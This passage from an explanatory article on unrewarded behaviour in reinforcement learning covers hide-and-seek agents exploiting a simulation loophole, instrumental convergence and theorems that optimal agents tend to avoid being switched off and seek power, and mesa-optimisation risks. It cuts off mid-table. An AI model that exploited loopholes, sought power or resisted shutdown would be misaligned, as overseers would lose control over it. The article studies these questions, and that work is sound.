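- after 380 million episodes in total, seekers climbed from a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter
- finally, hiders locked all the boxes before building their shelter

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Agents could ride boxes only because a loophole in the simulation let them grip a box while standing on it and still push themselves along.

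Over three training runs, the researchers tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. These measurements shifted as the strategies changed. For example, hiders locked more boxes during the preparation phase once seekers had learned to ride them. Return was less informative, since the hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered the last defence, probably because teams of one or two often had no time to lock every box.

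The seekers' behaviour determines whether locking a ramp is required, favoured or incidental. Locking it may be essential if the seekers climb into every shelter, but only uses up the hiders' preparation time if the seekers never use ramps. The comparison of best returns therefore needs a stated opponent as well as a stated tolerance.

The sequence also depended on the training setup. With less random variation in the arena, fewer stages appeared, and hiders sometimes ran around holding boxes as shields instead of building shelters. Runs with training batches of 16,000 or 8,000 short segments of play, instead of the standard 64,000, never converged.

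### Go openings and tit-for-tat

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), by Dharna, Lu and colleagues, collects researchers' accounts of surprising behaviour, including two cases with even simpler rewards. The first is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's system for the board game Go. It learned by playing against itself, and its only reward signal was whether it won or lost. The designers gave it the rules and a method of searching ahead, but no human games.

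Human players have developed standard opening sequences in the corners of the board, called joseki, over many centuries. David Silver, a leading researcher on the project, said in an interview that during 40 days of training the system discovered all the joseki that humans played. It later dropped some for its own variations, which professional players now study.

The rediscovery suggests that the game itself favours these sequences, much as optimal control and reinforcement learning produced similar helicopter landings. The sequences the system later dropped cannot have been required for strong play. This evidence is a participant's recollection, and it does not include a count of the openings or a measure of how closely they matched.

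The second case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In *LOQA* (2024), each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. A player therefore scores one point more in the current round by defecting, whatever the other does.

Repetition changes the incentives. A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against such a player, with discount factor γ, the returns are

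- always cooperating: −1 ÷ (1 − γ)
- always defecting: −2γ ÷ (1 − γ)

Cooperation is better when γ is above ½, but the best response to a player that always defects is still to defect. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection can therefore both be stable under the same reward.

Which outcome the agents reached depended on the learning rule. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, first trained ordinary learners, each of which improved its own return as if the other agent would not change. Over 50 runs, these mostly learned to defect. The researchers then introduced a rule called LOLA. If V¹ is the first agent's return and θ¹ and θ² are the two agents' policy parameters, an ordinary learner increases V¹(θ¹, θ²), whereas a LOLA learner increases

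V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²)

Here Δθ² is the opponent's next learning step, which depends on θ¹, so the agent can adjust its policy to influence what its opponent learns. Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat.

Retaliation becomes valuable when the opponent is still learning and could learn to exploit an agent that always cooperates. Against a fixed tit-for-tat opponent, an agent that would retaliate earns exactly as much as one that always cooperates, because tit-for-tat never defects first. Retaliation would count as incidental in that comparison.

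Dharna and colleagues describe the rediscovery of tit-for-tat as spontaneous and say it surprised the researchers. Foerster and colleagues did not program tit-for-tat, but they were looking for a way to produce reciprocity and designed LOLA to influence other learners, so this description needs some qualification.

Later work accepted the result but criticised the method. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes the result as a finding about tabular policies, which store their choices in a small table instead of a neural network. However, Foerster and colleagues also reported cooperation between neural-network agents in a grid-world game. *COLA* (2022) points out that each LOLA agent wrongly assumes its opponent is an ordinary learner when both use LOLA, and that the rule can push agents away from stable solutions. Researchers have proposed several modified algorithms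 to fix these problems.

M-FOS, a successor that needs no explicit model of the opponent, learned an extortion strategy. A player using this strategy gives its opponent a reason to cooperate but takes the larger share of the gains. Dharna and colleagues note that theorists had identified the strategy only within the previous fifteen years.

### Rewarding influence over the future

Like the single-goal agents mentioned earlier, the agents in *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), by Ji, Lin and colleagues, had no task reward. Their reward was an estimate of *empowerment*, which measures how much influence an agent has over its future. For example, if an agent has eight equally likely skills and the states that follow always reveal which one it used, its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If all eight skills led to the same result, its empowerment would be zero.

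Formally, the empowerment of a state s is the largest achievable value of

I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s)

where Z is the chosen skill, S₊ is a later state, and I is mutual information, the amount that one reveals about the other. Ji and colleagues trained two policies together. One moves to states with high estimated empowerment, and the other then carries out a randomly chosen skill from there.

They tested the method in Craftax-Classic, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools, eat, drink and fight enemies. The game has 22 achievements, but the agents got no reward for reaching them. The trained agents reached 7 or 8 per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method of exploring without a task reward. They collected wood and other materials, built crafting tables and made tools. Selected images also show houses that agents built from plants and crafting tables early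 in training.

To check whether the agents were simply learning to survive, Ji and colleagues compared them with agents that earned a reward of 1 for every step they stayed alive and nothing once they died. They report that the survival-rewarded agents learned only survival skills and none of the more complex crafting. The paper describes this comparison in one sentence, without figures, so it is hard to tell how large or consistent the difference was.

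The designers measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory, because an agent could otherwise gain influence over its own health by learning to harm itself. The inventory holds both materials and tools, so the reward measured control over the things the agents collected and made. Gathering and toolmaking are therefore not clearly secondary behaviours. Staying alive is a better example of a secondary behaviour. The reward did not measure health, but a dead agent can do nothing to its inventory.

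Another experiment by Ji and colleagues shows how much this choice can matter. They put a simulated four-legged "ant" in an arena with a ball. When they measured empowerment over the full state, including the ant's joints and position, the ant moved to the middle of the arena, where it had room to go in any direction. When they measured it over only the ball's position, the ant went to the ball.

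Baker and colleagues had encountered the same issue in their arena with agents rewarded for reaching rarely visited states. Those agents moved boxes most when the reward depended only on box positions, and much less when it depended on more of the state. Baker and colleagues considered this a serious limitation, because someone has to choose the interesting variables by hand. The newer results come from a richer game, but the designers still had to choose the variables.

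Two further facts call for caution about the achievement counts. For each step of play that counted towards the training budget, the method ran another 0.9 simulated steps that did not, which complicates comparison with earlier work. The method also reached more than nine achievements with a variant of the reward whose values were no longer a valid estimate of empowerment, so more achievements do not necessarily mean more empowerment.

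### How much of the specification lies outside the reward

The corridor robot learned to fetch the key only because the designer had locked the door. The published cases follow the same pattern on a larger scale. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one part of the setup and keep the rest the same.

| Study | What the reward measured | What the researchers changed | What happened |
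|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Speed, energy and staying up | Made the ground perfectly flat | All ten runs gave unstable gaits |
| Baker and colleagues | Whether seekers could see hiders | Reduced variation in the arena | Fewer strategies appeared |
| Foerster and colleagues | Each player's own payoffs | Replaced LOLA with ordinary learning | Agents mostly defected |
| Ji and colleagues | Influence over chosen variables | Chose the ball instead of the full state | The ant went to the ball |

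The length of a reward formula is therefore a poor guide to how much the designers specified. They may also have specified things through the terrain, the available actions, the rules for ending an episode, the opponents or the learning algorithm, which are harder to check than a formula. Baker and colleagues built the hide-and-seek arena but did not foresee the last two stages.

A skill learned this way may also depend on the setup that produced it. Baker and colleagues gave their trained agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. The agents did slightly better than untrained ones on three of them, but they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though hiders had built shelters throughout most of their training. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents could reuse what they had learned about perceiving the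 arena more easily than the skills themselves. The slower learning counts against the idea that the hiders had acquired a general aim of building shelters, though an agent could have such an aim and still be slow to adapt to a new reward.

### Striking cases and missing failures

One objection is that researchers publish and retell these cases because they are striking. This applies especially to *AI Finds A Way*, in which Dharna and colleagues gathered 26 accounts representing the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new first-hand accounts from the scientists involved, and the rest come from public interviews and publications, some with further details from the researchers. The collection concentrates on surprises that arose during other research and mostly leaves out tests staged to see whether a system will deceive or coerce people.

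This selection avoids one bias, since most of the researchers were not trying to provoke the behaviour they describe, but it still includes only behaviour that surprised them. A single well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of behaviour occurs, so the collection can show that much. The claim in its abstract that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace" is unsupported, because nobody knows how many training runs the 26 accounts came from. If 100 researchers had trained 200 agents each, the accounts would represent about one run in 770. The true rate could be much higher, since many surprises may have gone unnoticed or unreported.

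The individual experiments included 50 runs for LOLA, ten for the robot on flat ground, five for the empowered agents and three for hide-and-seek. These counts are more useful than anecdotes, but apart from the flat-ground failures, they mostly describe setups the researchers already knew to work. They give little indication of how many rewards, arenas and settings the researchers tried first.

To count unrewarded behaviours properly, researchers would first need to fix a list of training runs in advance, including failed runs and others that would not normally be published. They would also need to decide beforehand what counts as a regular behaviour and how to detect it, then look for dull habits, such as always using the left gripper, as carefully as they look for tool use. For each behaviour they found, they would need to retrain or constrain the agent to estimate the best return without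 it. Otherwise they would learn how often unrewarded behaviour appears, but not how much of it is required, favoured or incidental.

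## Why unrewarded behaviour is learned

Even a complete count of unrewarded behaviours would leave open why agents learn them. Four explanations cover most cases, and more than one can apply to the same behaviour:

- *Usefulness*: the behaviour leads to more reward later, as fetching the key does.
- *Constraint*: the dynamics (the rules by which actions change the state) leave few other ways to succeed. The corridor robot cannot carry the key from square 1 to square 5 without crossing square 3.
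- *Bias*: several policies are equally good, and the algorithm, the network, its starting weights or the exploration noise tips the agent towards one of them.
- *Coincidence*: the behaviour happened to accompany success, and training strengthened the two together.

Bias exists before the agent has earned any reward, whereas coincidence begins with a reward.

### How strongly training selects a useful behaviour

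Suppose training replaces an old policy with a new one. The *performance difference formula*, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002, gives the exact change in return. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced a popular training method, uses it in this form:

new return − old return = expected value of A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + …

The advantages A are the old policy's, but the states s and actions a come from following the new policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sketches the proof in a line. On average, each advantage equals the reward for the action, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. When we add up the advantages, every value after the first is added once and subtracted once, which leaves the new policy's return minus the old policy's value at the start.

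The half-trained corridor robot picked up the key half the time when it reached square 1, and the pick-up had an advantage of 0.266. If it now picks up the key every time, the return from the start rises by 0.9² × 0.266, or 0.215, because the pick-up comes after two moves and every other action on its route has zero advantage. This matches a direct calculation, in which the return doubles from 0.215 to 0.430.

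A related formula describes a single step of training. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), the policy keeps an adjustable score for each action in each state, and a higher score makes the action more likely. An exact training step changes the score in proportion to

(how often the policy visits the state) × (how often it takes the action there) × (the action's advantage)

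An action with zero advantage therefore gets no push in either direction. The push also depends on the middle factor, the probability that the agent takes the action. If the robot picked up the key only 1% of the time, the pick-up's advantage would be larger, at 0.526, but the push on its score would be about 25 times weaker than at 50%. Agents can therefore fail to learn a very useful behaviour because they rarely try it.

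In practice, agents estimate advantages from a limited number of episodes. If returns vary by about 1 between episodes for unrelated reasons, it takes about 10,000 episodes to reduce the error in the average to the size of a 0.01 advantage, and 100 million for a 0.0001 advantage. Training therefore barely selects for behaviour with a negligible effect on return, such as suppressing a rotor ripple that moves a quadrotor by 0.02 mm.

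If agents learn a behaviour because it is useful, they should stop doing it, or do it arbitrarily, when researchers remove its benefit and retrain them. They should also learn it sooner and more reliably when more reward depends on it.

### When there are few alternatives

The advantage formula does not explain a behaviour that the agent cannot avoid. If only one action is possible in a state, its value equals the average for that state, so its advantage is zero. The robot still crosses square 3 on every successful trip. It would do the same under any other reward that required it to carry something from one end of the corridor to the other. Only a change in the dynamics, such as a ladder from square 2 to square 5, would let it avoid square 3.

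Usefulness and constraint often occur together. Fetching the key, for example, is useful and is also the only way to open the door. Researchers could separate the two by adding a window next to the door that takes as many steps to climb through as the key takes to fetch and use. If some retrained robots then used the window, that would show that the earlier robots had all fetched the key because they had no alternative.

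Constraint also predicts that very different methods will arrive at the same behaviour. The helicopter landings described earlier fit this prediction.

### How a small bias grows

When two policies are equally good, we might expect training to leave the agent's initial preference alone. In fact, training can amplify it. Suppose that on square 1 an untrained robot picks up the key with its left gripper 30% of the time and with its right gripper 20% of the time, and otherwise wanders off. Both ways of picking it up have an advantage of 0.266. But the robot uses the left gripper more often, so each training step raises the left gripper's score by more:

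- left gripper: 0.3 × 0.266 = 0.080
- right gripper: 0.2 × 0.266 = 0.053

The gap between the scores widens as the robot learns to fetch the key, so rewarding pick-ups also strengthens its existing preference for the left gripper. By the time the robot picks up the key 99% of the time, the left gripper's share of pick-ups has risen from 60% to about 83%, and it keeps rising slowly after that. This calculation uses exact advantages, so nothing after the choice of starting weights is random.

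A robot that starts with a preference for the right gripper ends up favouring it after training. If the starting weights cause the habit, it should change when researchers draw new starting weights, but persist when they keep those weights and change only the chance events during training. If the algorithm or the type of network causes the habit, robots trained with most seeds should share it until researchers replace that component.

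### Coincidence and Skinner's pigeons

Psychologists studied a similar problem before reinforcement learning agents existed. *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (B. F. Skinner, 1948) describes an experiment in which hungry pigeons received food at regular intervals of about 15 seconds, regardless of what they did. Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise, another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

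Skinner's explanation was accidental reinforcement. Whatever a bird was doing when the food arrived became more likely, which made it more likely to coincide with the next delivery. One bird developed a sideways hop. After Skinner stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before the habit died out. The hop came back when he resumed the food. But when he let the habit die out again and restarted the timed deliveries, the bird began walking around the cage instead and never returned to hopping.

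In reinforcement learning terms, every action had a true advantage of zero, because the food came anyway. An agent that has not yet learned to predict a reward can estimate a positive advantage for whatever it was doing when the reward arrived. If its value function predicted the reward exactly, the estimate would be zero and the action would not be reinforced. Such coincidences should therefore have the most effect early in training, when value estimates are poor.

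The corridor robot could also learn habits this way. If it happens to turn in a circle before its first successful pick-up, training may strengthen the turning along with the rest of the episode. Turning takes extra steps, which lowers the return, so further training should remove it. A habit that doesn't lower the return could last indefinitely.

Later work cast doubt on Skinner's explanation of his results. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the experiment and recorded how behaviour changed between food deliveries. They found *interim activities* just after food and a *terminal response* that began late in the interval and lasted until the next delivery. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, explains why this contradicts Skinner. One bird already made a frequent response close to the time of food, and accidental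 reinforcement should have strengthened it. Instead, the bird abruptly switched to pecking at the wall around the food opening, which it had seldom done in earlier sessions. The other five birds made a similar switch.

A letter in the Association for Psychological Science's *Letter/Observer Forum* attributes the pecking to pigeons' shared disposition to peck when they expect food. The birds differed mainly in what they did between food deliveries. In the terms used here, the pecking looks like bias. But Timberlake and Lucas (1985) note that later studies supported both accidental reinforcement and its main rival, the theory that animals respond to signs of food with parts of their natural reaction to food. Staddon and Simmelhag themselves thought the rival theory could not explain everything.

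Researchers who study trained agents could make the same mistake as Skinner by assuming that coincidence explains what an agent always does just before it earns a reward. A bias that all such agents share would look the same in any one of them, so researchers can only tell the two explanations apart by comparing agents.

### Exploring towards a single goal

Few studies have traced an unrewarded behaviour to its cause in much detail. The best example concerns *single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning*, the algorithm mentioned earlier that explores well with no external reward. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) introduced it. The agent receives one goal state, such as a block lying in the left-hand bin, and no feedback on its progress.

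The agent has two parts. The *critic* estimates how likely an action is to lead to a particular later state. It converts the current state and action into one list of numbers and the later state into another. These lists are the agent's *representations*. The critic scores the pair by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Its learning is called "contrastive" because it adjusts the lists to give high scores to later states that followed an action and low scores to states taken from elsewhere in the agent's experience. The *actor*, or policy, favours actions that score highly for the goal. When it gathers experience, it always aims for that one goal.

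Liu and colleagues tested the method on a spiral maze and three tasks for a simulated robot arm. A random policy never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of any arm task. The single-goal agents first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts at putting a lid on a box, 9,329 at moving a block between bins and 15,895 at inserting a peg. Long before their first success, they learned to move the arm to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up. They also did things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as punching the lid so it flipped over.

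Physical constraints explain part of this sequence, because the arm cannot push a block until it can reach it, or lift the block until it can close its gripper. They don't explain why the agents kept trying new things without any sign of success. The choice of algorithm mattered a great deal. Other methods with the same single goal rarely reached it, including some that received a detailed reward for progress. The contrastive method also explored poorly when Liu and colleagues replaced the two lists with a single network that took in the state, action and goal together. They concluded that the representations drove exploration, but could not explain how.

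Bastankhah, Liu, Eysenbach and colleagues studied why the implicit reward described earlier, similarity to the goal, falls in places the agent has already searched. At first, the critic represents nearly all states similarly, so they all resemble the goal. The features these representations share don't help the critic tell states apart, so training gradually removes them from the representations of states the agent visits. Those states then resemble the goal less.

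Several experiments support this account:

- **No neural network.** The researchers built a simple version that stored 16 numbers for each state in a table. It still explored effectively. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three places, the states it visited most looked least like the goal before it first succeeded, and most like the goal afterwards.
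- **No shared representations.** When they stored a separate similarity score for every pair of states instead, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience and ended with a low success rate.
- **Random goals.** When the agent aimed for a new random goal in each episode, the states it visited often did not lose their similarity to the goal, and it tended to get stuck in small areas.
- **Altered representations.** The researchers gave one patch of a maze the same representation as the goal. The agent often made detours to the patch, even on trips that reached the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite representation, it avoided the room and found another way round.

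The altered representations are the most convincing evidence, because the researchers changed the supposed cause directly and the behaviour followed. The comparison with separate scores helps explain why a compact representation matters. The three-disk puzzle has 27 positions, too many for lists of 16 numbers to all be independent of one another, so the critic has to use its limited space efficiently. A critic that keeps separate scores doesn't have this constraint.

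Another experiment tested whether the agent had to gather its own experience. A single-goal agent that learned entirely from another single-goal agent's data solved the task consistently. When the data came from two standard exploration algorithms, the agent succeeded only some of the time. So the agent did not need to act for itself, but it needed the kind of experience that single-goal exploration produces to succeed consistently.

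The evidence for this account is weaker for the robot arm. Most of the experiments used mazes or the Tower of Hanoi, and the simple version was told in advance where each action would lead. For the block task, Bastankhah and colleagues showed that the arm moved towards places that resembled the goal, and that these places later stopped resembling it. They did not alter the arm's representations or separately show that this process produces grasping. The two studies also report different behaviour when the goal is impossible to reach. Liu and colleagues saw an agent get stuck and leave much of its maze unexplored, whereas the simple version eventually covered its whole maze and then wandered at random.

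Bias in the algorithm is therefore the main explanation for the exploration, and constraint is the main explanation for the order in which the agents learned the skills. Usefulness explains the behaviour only if we count the implicit reward. The final technique depended on the random seed. In the block task, one agent pushed the block against the wall of the bin and flicked it across, another lifted it and dropped it gently, and a third chose between these methods depending on where the block started. Liu and colleagues did not test whether these differences came from the starting weights or from chance events in training.

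### Behaviour that helps under most rewards

Some behaviours are useful for so many purposes that we can expect them without knowing the reward. A battery-powered robot, for example, needs to recharge whether its job is to open doors or sweep floors. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that capable agents with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this idea *instrumental convergence*.

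Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a formal version of part of the argument. In a simple example, an agent must go left, which leads to one final outcome, or right, where it can choose among three. The agent stays in whichever outcome it reaches, and only that outcome's reward matters. If we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is on the right with probability 3/4.

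The right branch is also worth more on average. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected reward is ½ on the left and ¾ for the best of the three outcomes on the right. Turner and colleagues define an agent's *power* in a state in roughly this way, as the average return it could achieve from there across many possible reward functions, excluding the reward for its current state.

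Their theorem does not require independent rewards. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and the highest reward is on the right in 18 of them. More generally, one set of long-run outcomes may contain a copy of another, meaning that we can match the smaller set to part of the larger one by swapping labels. In such cases, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. This version of the theorem applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited time, and it has further conditions on how the sets overlap with the other outcomes.

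Being switched off is usually a single outcome that the agent can never leave. If staying on lets the agent settle into several other outcomes, most rearrangements of the rewards favour staying on. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player. Under most reward functions, including many unlike the game's own score, the best policy avoids immediate capture because a live player can reach many more outcomes. The empowered agents described earlier stayed alive for a similar reason.

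### From optimal policies to trained ones

The theorem applies to optimal policies, which training rarely produces. It also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can observe them fully. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They expected the main conclusions to hold for trained policies but did not prove it.

A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), replaces optimality with a weaker requirement, *retargetability*, which roughly means that changing the agent's reward, or some other setting, can redirect it from one outcome to another. Suppose the agent in the example is careless and chooses each outcome with probability proportional to e^reward, where one outcome has a reward of 2 and the others have 0. If the reward of 2 is on the left, the agent goes left 71% of the time. If it is anywhere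 on the right, the agent goes right 90% of the time. The agent therefore still favours the right for three of the four possible positions of the reward, although it often makes poor choices. An agent that always turns left out of habit is not retargetable, so the argument does not apply to it.

The extension leaves open whether trained policies optimise the reward they were trained on. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts power-seeking only to the extent that they do. Turner questioned that assumption in an essay the same year, *Reward is not the optimization target*.

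The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises different objections. One is that an agent may not pursue power even when power would help it achieve its goals. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent with several goals may likewise give up power to serve another goal. A single reward function can represent such trade-offs, but then whether the agent seeks power depends on what that function rewards.

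Thorstad also argues that the result depends on how we divide the world into states. He imagines replacing the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. We can do something similar in the small example by splitting the outcome on the left into four. There are then seven outcomes, and with independent rewards the best is on the left four times in seven. This reverses the prediction, even though the four new outcomes might differ only in what the agent is dreaming about. Thorstad argues that either Dreamland would be an easy way to make agents accept being switched off, or agents would value its states alike, in which case we can learn little about what they will do by counting states.

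The second possibility seems more plausible for most rewards that people use. A reward for opening doors does not depend on imaginary sheep, so the four outcomes would have equal rewards. Counting states is informative only when the reward could plausibly differ between them. Turner and colleagues also note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice.

When we know an agent's reward, we can compare the best returns with and without the behaviour, so we don't need to count rearrangements. The theorem is more helpful when the reward is unknown or likely to change, because we can use it to guess which behaviours to look for. Researchers could check this guess by training agents on many different rewards in the same environment and seeing how often the behaviour appears.

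### Testing the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different response to changes in the training setup. Suppose there are two keys on square 1, one red and one blue, and only the red one opens the door. A trained robot always takes the red key. Researchers could investigate why in four steps:

1. **Vary the seeds and the algorithm.** Train more robots with new starting weights and new chance events, changing one at a time, and then try a different learning method.
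2. **Change the dynamics.** Add another way through the door that takes the same number of steps.
3. **Remove the benefit.** Change the lock so that either key opens it. Both keys should remain equally easy to pick up, because any new cost would discourage the behaviour whatever its original cause.
4. **Retrain from scratch after each change.** Keep everything else the same.

The results would point to different explanations.

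| Explanation | What retrained agents should do |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | Take either key once both open the door |
| Constraint | All take the red key, under any algorithm that succeeds, until another way through exists |
| Bias | Still prefer red when both keys work, until the weights, network, algorithm or exploration noise changes |
| Coincidence | Settle on different keys when both work, even from the same starting weights |

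The first and last rows can look alike because, once the red key has no benefit, coincidence may determine which key a robot takes. Researchers also need the original results to tell the two rows apart. If nearly every robot took the red key when only that key worked, usefulness or constraint explains the original preference.

Researchers also need enough training runs to tell a pattern from chance. If robots were equally likely to settle on either key, three runs would all agree 25% of the time, five runs about 6% of the time, and ten runs about 0.2% of the time. So even if all three hide-and-seek runs described earlier settled on the same one of two equally good habits, that would be weak evidence against chance.

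Retraining matters because an agent may keep a behaviour after it stops being useful. If the door in the original corridor is unlocked, a robot that goes straight to it gets a return of 0.81, while one that fetches the key first gets 0.48. A robot trained with the door locked might still fetch the key, because it never encountered an unlocked door in training, but one trained from the start with the door unlocked should learn to leave the key on the floor.

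## Whether the controller optimises or only looks as if it does

A robot that still fetches the key after someone has unlocked the door might be pursuing keys, or it might be repeating a route that training fixed in its weights. Usefulness, constraint, bias and coincidence explain how it acquired the habit, but not what the network computes when it acts.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A training algorithm fits this definition because it searches through network weights for ones that score well on the base objective, here the return. The trained network may fit it too, which would make it a learned optimiser, or *mesa-optimiser*. The objective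 it searches with may differ from the return.

Under this definition, producing good results does not make something an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. Behaviour is also a poor guide to objectives, because we can always write down an objective that fits it. Any system, even a brick, gets a perfect score on an objective that gives 1 for doing whatever that system does and 0 for anything else.

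Hubinger and colleagues raise two safety problems. One is that the learned objective may be wrong. The other, *unintended optimisation*, is that training may produce a system that searches even though its designers didn't intend it to. Such a system could take extreme actions, well outside its intended job, if they scored highly on its objective.

### Why training might produce a search

Hubinger and colleagues' reasons for expecting learned search were theoretical, because they thought it would occur mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also raised most of the objections to expecting it.

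Their main argument starts from the premise that good performance takes a certain amount of selection among possible policies, measured in bits, where each bit halves the options. Training can do this selection in advance, or the network can do some of it while running. Suppose training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Building a network that can do x bits of search costs f(x) bits, and the rest is divided among the situations. Each situation then gets

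(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

bits in total. Let P be 1,000, and let a 10-bit search cost 200. With 10 situations, each gets 90 bits with the search and 100 without it. With 100 situations, each gets 18 bits with the search and only 10 without. The search pays for itself once N exceeds 200 ÷ 10 = 20, so varied environments favour it.

The weak premise is that every situation needs its own policy. If one simple rule covers all 100 situations, training can learn it once, and search adds little. A simple rule is enough for tic-tac-toe and for hovering, where one feedback rule handles most small disturbances. Chess and Go have far more variety, and engineers had built a search procedure into the best programs for them in 2019. Hubinger and colleagues call their formula a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

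A further argument is that training tends to favour simple policies, and a short search program can produce a complicated policy. Listing the way through a maze with 10,000 two-way junctions takes 10,000 bits. A path-finding program of 300 characters takes 2,400 bits and also solves other mazes if it is given their layouts. But the program is slow to run, and a network must act after a limited number of computing steps, which favours ready-made rules over search. It is also unclear how far ordinary training favours short programs, since it adjusts weights directly.

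They also suggest that a system trained to predict people may have to represent how people pursue goals, and could use the same computations to pursue goals itself. Even if it could, this doesn't explain why training would connect those computations to the system's own actions. The suggestion also doesn't apply to a drone or a corridor robot.

All three arguments face the problem of *reachability*. Training usually improves a network in small steps, and a partly built search algorithm may not improve performance at all. Hubinger and colleagues expected memory and repeated computation to make search easier to reach. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) studied "thought" actions, which earn no reward and do not change the outside world. They proved that whether an agent learns to use thought actions depends on its initial policy,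 and showed that choosing one is equivalent to improving the policy for a step before acting. They also found that open-source language models meet the conditions their theory requires. Pretraining may therefore supply parts that are hard to build from scratch through reward training.

### Four ways to hold a rotor steady

A rotor has a target speed of 495 rad/s, and e is its current error, so e = −10 means that it is turning at 485. At each step, a controller chooses a correction c, and the error becomes

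0.9e + c

Four controllers could do the job:

- **A thermostat** adds 9 if the rotor is slow, subtracts 9 if it is fast, and otherwise does nothing.
- **A feedback law** sets c = −0.9e.
- **A lookup table** lists a correction of +9 for an error of −10, and −9 for an error of +10. For anything else it gives 0.
- **A planner** uses the formula to predict the result of every available correction, then picks the one that leaves the smallest squared error.

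If every disturbance in training changes the rotor's speed by exactly 10 rad/s, all four controllers issue identical commands and return it to 495 rad/s in one step. Yet only the planner is an optimiser. The thermostat never compares possible actions, though it is the easiest of the other three to mistake for an optimiser because its target looks like an explicit goal.

New conditions distinguish some of them. The table shows the error left after one step when the speed drops by 20 rad/s, and when it drops by 10 rad/s but a motor fault halves the effect of every correction.

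| Controller | Larger drop | Motor fault |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | −9 | −4.5 |
| Feedback law | 0 | −4.5 |
| Lookup table | −18 | −4.5 |
| Planner with an up-to-date model | 0 | 0 |

The planner handles the fault only because its model includes the fault. With the old model, the planner would match the feedback law in every possible test, since −0.9e is the exact solution to the planner's problem. An engineer could also write a feedback law that adjusts to faults, so coping with a new situation is evidence of search but not proof of it.

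Evan Hubinger said in an interview on the podcast AXRP that a network that searches and a network that follows rules of thumb can behave identically throughout training and then differ in new conditions. Training produces one or the other depending on its biases towards some internal structures over others, so he prefers to define an optimiser by its internal structure.

Even if we knew that a controller was a planner, we could not infer its objective from steady rotor speeds. A planner that scored only position and energy use would also keep the speeds steady, because fluctuations waste power. We could test whether the objective also includes steadiness by sending a gust that the controller can resist only by varying the rotor speeds. A planner that prioritised position would vary them, while one that gave steadiness enough weight would let the aircraft drift. Researchers have to look inside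 the network and change what they find there to identify the computation itself.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The usual reward, which does not measure planning, is −0.1 per step, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off and +10 for finishing the level.

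The agents use a network design called DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has no built-in model of the game or search procedure. The most studied version passes information through three layers three times before each move, and carries its internal state over to the next. This memory and repeated computation might make search easier to learn.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all, and another predicted the agent's own movements. Each used only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for that square, yet both predicted far better than probes that saw the board. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before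 moving, the predictions improved as the network kept computing.

A probe can read information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one, by rotating and reflecting 50 designs. The routes were for the agent in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers then changed the network's internal numbers so that the probes would read "never" along the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made similar edits using random probes.

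| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
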